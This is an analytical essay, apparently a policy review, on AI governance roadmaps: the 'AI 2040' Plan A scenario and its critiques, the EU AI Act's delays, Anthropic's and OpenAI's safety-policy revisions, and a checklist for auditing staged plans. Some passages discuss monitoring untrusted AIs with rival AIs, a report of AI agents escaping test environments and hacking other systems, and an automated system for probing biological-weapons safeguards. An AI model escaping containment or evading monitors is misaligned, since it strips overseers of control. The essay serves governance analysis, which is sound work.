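| Mid-2030s | Developers pause at the level of top human experts | AI is about as capable as people can reliably control | The Consortium | Secure data centres and constant monitoring |
| About 2040 | Handover, then superintelligence | People are very certain that the AIs are aligned | National governments | The AIs' alignment |

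In AI 2040, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Officials become willing to negotiate after several shocks like the one in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in hacking ability. China signs because it is losing the race and would prefer a forced tie.

Controlling new chips is the easier half of the second step, because so few companies make them. Officials trace existing chips with methods much like those in MIRI's draft agreement, and AI 2040 estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of them. Owners then move these chips to licensed sites, where the rival country's auditors can check that the monitoring equipment works. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready, so engineers would need proper funding by early 2027 or 2028 to be ready for a deal in early 2029.

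The United States and China each put their new data centres within the other's reach to deter cheating, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival regularly sends them coded permission to continue. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Companies publish their algorithms and training code but keep their model weights secret, so that nobody can strip out the safeguards. The Consortium can ban methods that look too dangerous. In the story, its members are ready to resume training in January 2030, but co-author Thomas Larsen says they could wait longer. In AI Futures Project's list of further research, he admits that the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether they can prevent weight theft.

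Existing companies then train and sell models up to the limit, which both countries raise at the same rate. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

During the pause, up to billions of AIs work on alignment. They might not be trustworthy, so people keep them in secure sites and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. AI 2040 does not expect these measures to hold a superintelligence. Alexander describes about ten years of alignment research, but a pause that begins in the mid-2030s leaves only about five before 2040.

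At the handover, people keep control of everyday policy. The AIs make the final decision on a few matters that could end civilisation, so they could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows quickly in the story, but Alexander says the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it.

The last trigger, being "very certain", is the weakest because it is the kind of standard that Bowman's LeCun Test rules out. The handover is also the only step with no fallback. If a monitoring system fails in 2034, the Consortium can still shut down the chips, but after the handover people would need the AIs' cooperation to take anything back.

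### Why the plan doesn't go slower

AI 2040 gives the same reasons that Alexander gives against a halt. During a long delay, the deal could collapse, a secret project could succeed, and ordinary computers could become powerful enough for dangerous training.

The estimate for secret projects depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). The authors think a secret project might have about a thirtieth of what a leading company had before the deal. If that company would have needed one year, the secret project would need

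1 year × 6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14 years

This is consistent with the statement in AI 2040 that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. But the ends of Larsen's interval give 6 and 22 years. If it took 6 years, a project that began in 2029 would succeed in 2035, during the pause.

AI 2040 presents the failure of the deal as a greater risk than a secret project. It gives around a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040, and around a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then. Spread evenly over eleven years, the risk to the deal is about 6 percent a year.

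A planner can use that rate to decide whether another year of delay is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that the deal collapses during the year, *L* the amount by which a collapse would raise the probability of catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety research would lower it. Waiting is better if

*d* > *rL*

Suppose a collapse would raise the probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. If the chance of collapse is 6 percent a year, waiting a year adds 3 points of risk, so that year's research has to remove more than 3 to justify the wait. Research might easily do that at the start of the pause, when expert-level AIs are new, but fail to later. A fixed date of 2040 doesn't allow for this change, and the Consortium would do better to review its estimates of the added and removed risk every year.

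### What the chips do if the deal collapses

While the limits on capability hold, the Consortium's members keep building data centres. Tom Davidson thinks this could make a collapse much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then putting up huge structures of dry wood to study the fire safely.

His figures come mostly from the authors' own work. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster.

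| Deal collapses in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

The last row is hard to believe, because having more chips doesn't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. But even an explosion that lasted two months would leave governments little time to react. Cheaters could also immediately start using banned methods that had already been published.

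AI 2040 proposes to deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centres. Davidson doubts that the victim would discover the cheating within days, or could reach the data centres before the cheater defended them. Most of all, he doubts that the victim would attack at all. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike first, whereas Plan A needs the victim to strike knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, the victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

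China would have particular reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but after mutual destruction it would have only a tenth as much, because the two countries' stored chips would remain in roughly their pre-deal proportions. Davidson suggests that AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI an irreversible military decision years before anyone had solved alignment.

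He would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of existing data centres. But better software leaks to secret projects much more easily than hardware does. Large models that reason in readable text are also probably easier to align than smaller ones that reason in signals people can't read.

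AI 2040 concedes much of this, saying that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and destruction are reliable. Larsen has asked for a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which he thinks would be easier to enforce. A commenter under AI Futures Project's launch announcement estimated that heavy limits on chips might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years, and was told that this was one of about five plans competitive with the published one. Since nobody knows yet whether the deterrent would work, Davidson's order seems the better one to start with.

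### Public research and more efficient methods

Another reader of the launch announcement thinks AI 2040 focuses too much on data centres and too little on ideas. If researchers can publish freely, the reader argues, someone may discover a way to train superintelligence on modest hardware, and everyone will have it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built their companies on the transformer, which Google's researchers had published. The reader would treat advanced AI research like nuclear secrets, with security clearances and prison for leaks, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

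A single published discovery could make a secret project much faster. If a new method did the same work with a third of the computing power, a project with a thirtieth of the leading company's computing power would progress as if it had a tenth. By Larsen's estimate, the 14 years would shrink to 6, or to about 2.3 with a method ten times as efficient.

AI 2040 replies that Plan A does slow the search for new methods, since regulators can ban dangerous lines of work and companies have less reason to look for a breakthrough if they have to give it away. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy might not protect the deal, because if officials from both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn of an efficient method and could run it in secret.

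That last point is strong, but it applies at least as much to open publication, which gives the method to the same two governments and everybody else. One of the authors says, in a discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that the plan doesn't depend on total transparency and could work with a filtered version. A roadmap could reasonably begin with the filtered version, because governments can open an archive later but can't close it once people have copied it.

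### Whether the two governments would agree

Inspectors can verify a deal only after both sides have agreed to one. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A wins China over with access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Davidson worries that if the deal failed after China had caught up, China might win the race that followed, and he thinks this could produce a global dictator.

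Mowshowitz, in thezvi's survey of reactions, agrees that terms acceptable to both countries would be hard to find. But he argues that countries often make deals that looked impossible until shortly before, and that such powerful AI would give them much to gain. He compares this with the pandemic, when measures that had seemed unthinkable in January 2020 became normal within months. The comparison suggests that governments can act quickly in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that rivals can reach an agreement, since governments mostly imposed those measures on their own citizens.

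The story also gives little guidance for disputes over something less than open cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of both countries' data centres, and whether the story's writers want a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". They replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation suggests one. A joint panel could suspend a single data centre for a month while it investigated, then widen the suspension if the owner refused to cooperate.

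Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since reconsidered which step of their plan should come first. *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August, says it may be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal better models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

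In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a measure of this kind. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say governments should use that year to set up Plan A or Plan S. By December, Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause before negotiations began.

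This change does little harm to the plan, because American regulation would be useful with or without a treaty. But the scenario had been out for less than a month when its authors began to doubt its opening step, which shows how quickly such a detailed scenario can go out of date.

### Too many steps that must all succeed

Plan A needs at least five things to go right. The two governments have to sign, inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, the threat of destruction has to deter cheating, people have to keep control of expert-level AIs, and researchers have to solve alignment before the handover. If each has an 80 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

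0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the plan's five steps were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of success, the plan would fail about two times out of three. But the steps aren't independent. Governments that trust each other enough to sign an agreement are also more likely to cooperate with inspectors and respect the capability limit. If the same conditions decided every step, all five would succeed or fail together, and the plan would have an 80 percent chance of success.

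Success at one step can also make another harder. For instance, expert-level AIs could help a cheater find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. With enough conflicts like this, the overall chance of success could fall well below 33 percent, and in theory to zero.

Some failures are also recoverable. If inspectors miss more chips than expected, the Consortium can keep the limit lower for longer. If half of all failures were recoverable, each step would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding, and all five together would have about a 59 percent chance. Adding fallbacks can therefore improve a plan a lot, often more than making a strong step slightly stronger.

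Mowshowitz points out that a scenario without any unlikely events would be very unlikely. This is a fair defence of the story but a weaker one of the plan, because planners can choose how many lucky events they rely on. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of Plan A, calls its approach "selective optimism" and finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are predictions. AI 2040 has a supplement meant to separate the two, and acknowledges that the story format makes this difficult.

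The plan should be judged against the alternatives. AI 2040 predicts that an unrestrained race would end in extinction or in a tiny group holding all the power, and by that standard a one-in-three chance of success would be an improvement. But that leaves a two-in-three chance of failure, and if Davidson is right, a deal that fails in 2036 could leave people in much greater danger than if there had never been a deal.

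### Life under the plan

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, thinks Plan A gives governments far too much control. He objects that a small elite would decide which research people may do and how much computing power the world may have. He also thinks the inspection system is designed to catch countries that break the deal, with little to stop governments from abusing the system itself. He would deal with most problems by trial and error and use precautionary rules only for a few dangers, such as engineered diseases.

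The reply to this criticism says he misread AI 2040. It says that under the plan, more companies would reach the frontier, private firms would still compete, and the public could see the evidence behind each ban. It also argues that an American president can already block AI companies' exports and force them to cooperate, so the plan would mainly let everyone else see what the government sees. A reader objected that a government that uses those powers today loses political support and might lose in court. The objection matters because an emergency power becomes more dangerous when officials use it routinely.

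Many others said the chip rules amounted to a surveillance state. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He complains that people in technology tend to claim that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary rules. His case on chips is good, because the plan concerns specialised hardware in large data centres. But the chip rules are among the milder parts of Plan A. Governments would also ban lines of research and confine the fastest economic growth to zones that foreign inspectors monitor.

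They would do so because growth itself could upset the balance. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase about ninefold in ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown.

In AI 2040, the American government pays every citizen a dividend as AI takes over most office work. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase, while an economy that doubled annually would only quadruple in the same period. AI 2040 ties the dividend to computing power and adjusts it for rapidly falling prices, so these aren't ordinary dollars, and it is hard to tell what a family could buy with them.

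Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic argument weak in *Superintelligence soon*, even for readers who accept the technological one. Krier thinks *AI 2040* moves too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and in use throughout the economy. The authors say they have argued for fast growth at length and that he didn't engage with their reasons. If Krier is right, the plan's limits on AI might still make sense, but the dividend would be far too small to replace people's wages. A government that adopted Plan A would need a more ordinary safety net for at least the first few years.

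### If progress is slow

Alexander grants that he is wrong about everything if AI leads only to some useful inventions in the 2040s, and he thinks the plan would hardly matter in that case. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that it would matter, because a slowdown would needlessly delay those inventions and leave people with fewer ways to deal with falling birth rates and other problems. Someone else replied that AI could still concentrate power without superintelligence, but wished AI 2040 had given more thought to a world in which recursive self-improvement stalls.

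The capability limit would do little harm in that world, because companies couldn't build anything that exceeded it. The other measures would still be expensive. Companies would have moved their data centres to Mongolia and Canada and given away their research, and investors would have less reason to fund more research.

Davidson describes a worse possibility, that a shortage of chips might be what prevents an intelligence explosion. If so, building ten thousand times as much computing power under Plan A could create the danger the plan was meant to control.

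AI 2040 could reduce both drawbacks by adding a milestone for slow progress. For example, if independent evaluators found in 2032 that AI had less than doubled the speed of AI research, the Consortium could drop the rules on publication and the location of data centres, and keep only the chip registry and inspections. It should also delay the next large round of construction until it knew whether chips had limited progress.

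## Checking that the stages are kept

A milestone has no effect unless someone checks whether it has been reached and acts on the result. Governments often can't show that they have carried out their own plans. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 AI requirements for the American federal government. Using public records, the reviewers could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them. Agencies may have met some of the others, but the public can't tell without published records.

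Staged plans tend to fail in four ways, each of which leaves signs:

- **Dates slip.** Legislators amend the law shortly before a deadline, or the deadline passes and nobody mentions it.
- **Planners rewrite a threshold as it comes near.** The new wording appears soon after tests stop giving a clear "no".
- **An early step replaces the later ones.** Officials point to a register or report they already have as a reason to wait.
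- **Nobody has the authority to declare a milestone reached.** Well-informed people give different verdicts, and no one has to settle the matter.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages.

| Rules | Original date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Kept |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Kept |
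| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Kept |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act requires a hiring system, for example, to be appropriately accurate, and a technical standard would tell its developer how to measure that, but the standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to a wish to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply, as does the law firm Pinsent Masons. The legislators had set a date for the requirements without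 making sure that the standards and guidelines would be ready by then.

The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes a draft that made the start date depend on when the standards became available, with a delay of up to 16 months. The final text has fixed dates instead, as the trade body Leaseurope reported. For stand-alone systems, the fixed date is the latest the draft would have allowed.

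Under the draft, the rules could have started sooner if the standards had arrived early, but companies that help write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date avoids that problem as long as legislators don't move it again.

The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that had gambled on a delay were proved right. More companies may therefore gamble next time. If legislators postpone by *d* months with probability *p* every time a deadline comes up, the expected further delay is

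*d* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If each postponement lasts 16 months, the expected total delay is about 5 months when the chance of postponement at each deadline, *p*, is 25 percent, 16 months when it is 50 percent and 48 months when it is 75 percent.

The Act at least made the delay public. The high-risk rules would have applied by default on 2 August, so to delay them, legislators had to pass an amendment and defend it. China's State Council, by contrast, could drop its draft AI law by leaving it off a list. Besides delaying the high-risk rules, the Omnibus banned further kinds of AI and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

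SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stressed that the Act's general start date hadn't moved, and ComplexDiscovery reported in July that the AI Office's full powers were still on track. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine in Illinois.

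The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, because their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission got its powers on time but can't use them in response to some of the most dangerous incidents so far.

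### The deadline for international red lines

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, and to make those limits "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. Neither the Paris Call nor the 2024 American–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons sets general limits. The EU's bans are enforceable only within the EU. António Guterres's one-year deadline for a global framework in effect moved the target to late 2027, and nobody had to explain why governments were about to miss the original target.

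The call set a clear date but was addressed to governments in general, so no particular government was responsible for meeting it. It also had no fallback, such as a promise from a few sympathetic governments to put the red lines into their own laws if the talks hadn't produced an agreement by the deadline.

### How Anthropic's safety policy changed

Company safety frameworks are easier to rewrite than laws. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relied on if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summarised it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes since the 2023 policy. The table shows the most important changes that loosened or narrowed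 a requirement.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing can wait six months instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests, no longer directly to stronger safeguards. | Frequent tests left too little time for good ones. The ability, at the level first chosen, didn't justify the stronger safeguards. |
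| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before its models reach the present one. | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for the model weights no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by users is the likelier route to harm. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. | If careful companies stop alone, careless ones set the pace. |
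| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research doesn't count a speed-up from AI that other factors cancel out. | The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. |

Anthropic also made some rules stricter. It added the threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026, it gave the power to ask for outside reviews to the trust that helps oversee the company.

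Most of the changes look reasonable one at a time, but the timing of some is awkward. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, then doubled the interval between rounds. Rushed tests are a problem, but a grace period of a few weeks would have dealt with a three-day delay. The company also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month it first had to meet that standard. Its argument for doing so may be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

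The largest change followed a similar pattern. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for AI research, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had come out. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

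Anthropic could have hidden the problem by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It decided against this because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Critics still objected to the change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says it abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The post also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who had written about if-then commitments in 2024, argued for the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post, replies that earlier versions had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise was never as firm as many people thought.

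*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change to Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI already had such a clause. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, sorted models into four levels of risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut these to two. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI stopped using the framework for persuasion, which it now handles through its other rules. It also put more weight on automated tests because it was improving its models more often.

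The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI has to:

1. confirm that the risks in the world have really changed;
2. announce the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions are useful, especially the announcement, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The most careless developer can also lower the standard for every developer that has a similar clause.

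Anthropic's current policy works the other way round, since its commitments become stricter when rivals behave well. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match their protections.

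Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is careless. A roadmap has to plan for this situation because the leading American companies are so close together. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If its argument for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, its board and the trust have to approve the decision.

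### Who declares that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell when a milestone has been reached. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). The speed-up must be measured against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, AI must be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

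Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to research effort. Computing power drives part of the progress, so AI would have to speed up the discovery of better methods two to three times. If experiments and human effort matter about equally in finding those methods, effort must increase by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the figure now at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

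In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed". The day after the review, Cotra concluded from METR's broader study that the threshold had been crossed.

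Anthropic then said, in a document dated 9 November, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true because only the first is about a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

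Relying on expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions.

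It is also unclear what crossing the threshold triggers. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic hasn't named such a model. The policy also requires other measures, including keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. None of these requirements automatically stops development. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

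Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety could keep up. The pause may be a better response than anything the threshold required, but it depended on the company's judgement rather than a rule.

METR's work shows that an outside verifier can disagree in public. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* replied that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. But METR can't declare the threshold crossed. A law could give METR or another evaluator that power, or at least require a company to treat the threshold as crossed until the evaluator agrees that it hasn't been.

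### When the first step replaces the rest

Gaikwad and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a government is working through a plan or has stopped after the easy steps. They studied North Carolina, which published an AI roadmap in July 2026. Each of its 25 recommendations has an owner and a date. They interviewed nine members of the council that advised on the roadmap and compared 49 AI policy documents from 19 states.

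North Carolina began by requiring state agencies to keep lists of the AI systems they use. Agencies must also notify people whom those systems may affect, but by its own terms the policy creates no enforceable rights. A person who loses a benefit can use the ordinary appeals process, but has little reason to question AI's role without knowing the agency used it.

This order has innocent explanations. A governor can direct agencies to make lists, but new legal rights need the legislature, where two relevant bills have been stuck in committee since 2025. Agencies also lack staff, and one council member said that the budget contains mandates while the strategic roadmap contains only recommendations.

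The researchers describe three possibilities. In planned sequencing, the state later adds the missing protections. In deferral, each step leaves binding rules to another step, and none is ever made. In "legitimacy before protection", the lists and the roadmap win public trust, and officials then treat the problem as solved. The roadmap's dates can help show which of these is happening.

| Date | What is due | What planned sequencing predicts |
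| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | A way for the public to give feedback | It names the office that receives a concern and what that office can do |
| March 2027 | Disclosure of AI in decisions about benefits | It reaches claimants and links to an appeal |
| June 2027 | The council's next report | It matches each recommendation to a legal provision |
| 2027 session | New legislation | Bills that match the recommendations move forward |

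Deferral predicts that officials will only restate their promises on these dates. Legitimacy before protection predicts that they will cite the roadmap or its public dashboards as proof that people are safe, or as a reason to wait.

Dated predictions make this a much better test than asking officials about their intentions. But deferral and legitimacy before protection can happen together, and most officials will praise their own dashboards whatever they plan to do next. A clearer sign of deferral would be a legislator who shelves a bill and gives the roadmap as the reason. A shortage of staff could also look like deferral, so an auditor could check whether the state has asked for money to carry out the next step. The state may meet only two of the four predictions, so someone should decide before the first date how to score a mixed result.

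The researchers don't claim that legitimacy came before protection in North Carolina. They interviewed council members but no residents, so they can't say how the systems have affected people.

The federal record shows why the later steps need attention. Agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. In 2024, the government also required them to notify people, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeals. A year later it dropped the notice and opt-out requirements but kept the lists. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois could be checked in the same way. If legislators start citing those laws as a reason not to require testing, the first step, disclosure, has begun to replace the second.

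### Learning or retreat

Revising a rule counts as learning when the people revising it have found out something about the danger or the safeguards, and the new rule protects people at least as well as the old one. If the main thing that has changed is the cost, the competition or the chance of missing the target, the revision is a retreat. A retreat can still be the right decision, because a promise doesn't protect people if nobody can keep it, but the planner should call it a retreat.

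By this standard, Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 was mostly a retreat. Two of its three reasons, slow government and the difficulty of acting alone, had nothing to do with how dangerous the models were. The third was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, but uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for more caution. Anthropic had itself added safeguards in individual cases when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

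The July rewording looks more like learning than evasion. Suspicion was reasonable, because the rewording narrowed the threshold and took effect only a week before the date covered by the August risk report. But in November Anthropic declared the threshold met without waiting for conclusive data, which a company trying to avoid it probably wouldn't have done.

The EU delayed its rules after legislators learned that standards take longer to write than they had assumed. It kept the rules, but people applying for jobs or benefits will wait 16 months longer for protection. Missing standards would be a much weaker excuse for another delay in 2027, because legislators now know how long standards take to write.

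Auditors can spot retreats more easily by scoring a planner against both the old text and the new one. The EU's rules for stand-alone systems, for example, are on schedule under the 2026 timetable but 16 months late under the original. Anthropic makes this comparison possible by keeping its old policies and goals online. It also says it will try not to lower its goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It has met at least one of its harder goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months before the target date, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged the result by comparing the system's findings with those of outside hackers who had competed for rewards.

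### A checklist for auditing a roadmap

For each stage, an auditor can ask five questions:

1. **Named owner.** Who has to carry out this step, and does that person have the legal power and the money? North Carolina named an owner for every recommendation, but for its own AI systems it named no law or budget line that would give people a right.
2. **Observable milestone.** Would two outsiders with the same evidence agree on whether it has happened? If not, the plan needs a simpler measure or a person whose verdict is final.
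3. **Default if the deadline is missed.** What happens the next day if everyone does nothing? The safest default is usually that the stricter rule applies.
4. **Outside verifier.** Who can see the evidence, publish a disagreement and declare the milestone reached? Where AI makes decisions about individuals, those individuals are verifiers too, and need an office that must answer their complaints by a fixed date.
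5. **Rule for revision.** Who can change the stage, and how late? A plan could forbid anyone to weaken a stage in the six months before it is due, unless an outside body agrees that there is an emergency. The planner should publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason.

The table applies these questions to the plans above.

| | EU rules for high-risk AI | Anthropic's threshold for AI research | Red-lines call | North Carolina's roadmap |
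| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Regulators | The chief executive and a responsible officer | None | One for each recommendation |
| Milestone | A date | A doubling of progress, which experts dispute | A date, but no agreed limits | Dates, with vague content |
| Default | The rules apply | More safeguards and reports, but no automatic pause | None | None that binds the state |
| Verifier | Regulators and courts | Outside reviewers, who can't make the final decision | None | The state's own council reports in June 2027 |
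| Revision | A new law | The board approves, and Anthropic publishes the change | None | The state can rewrite its own advice |
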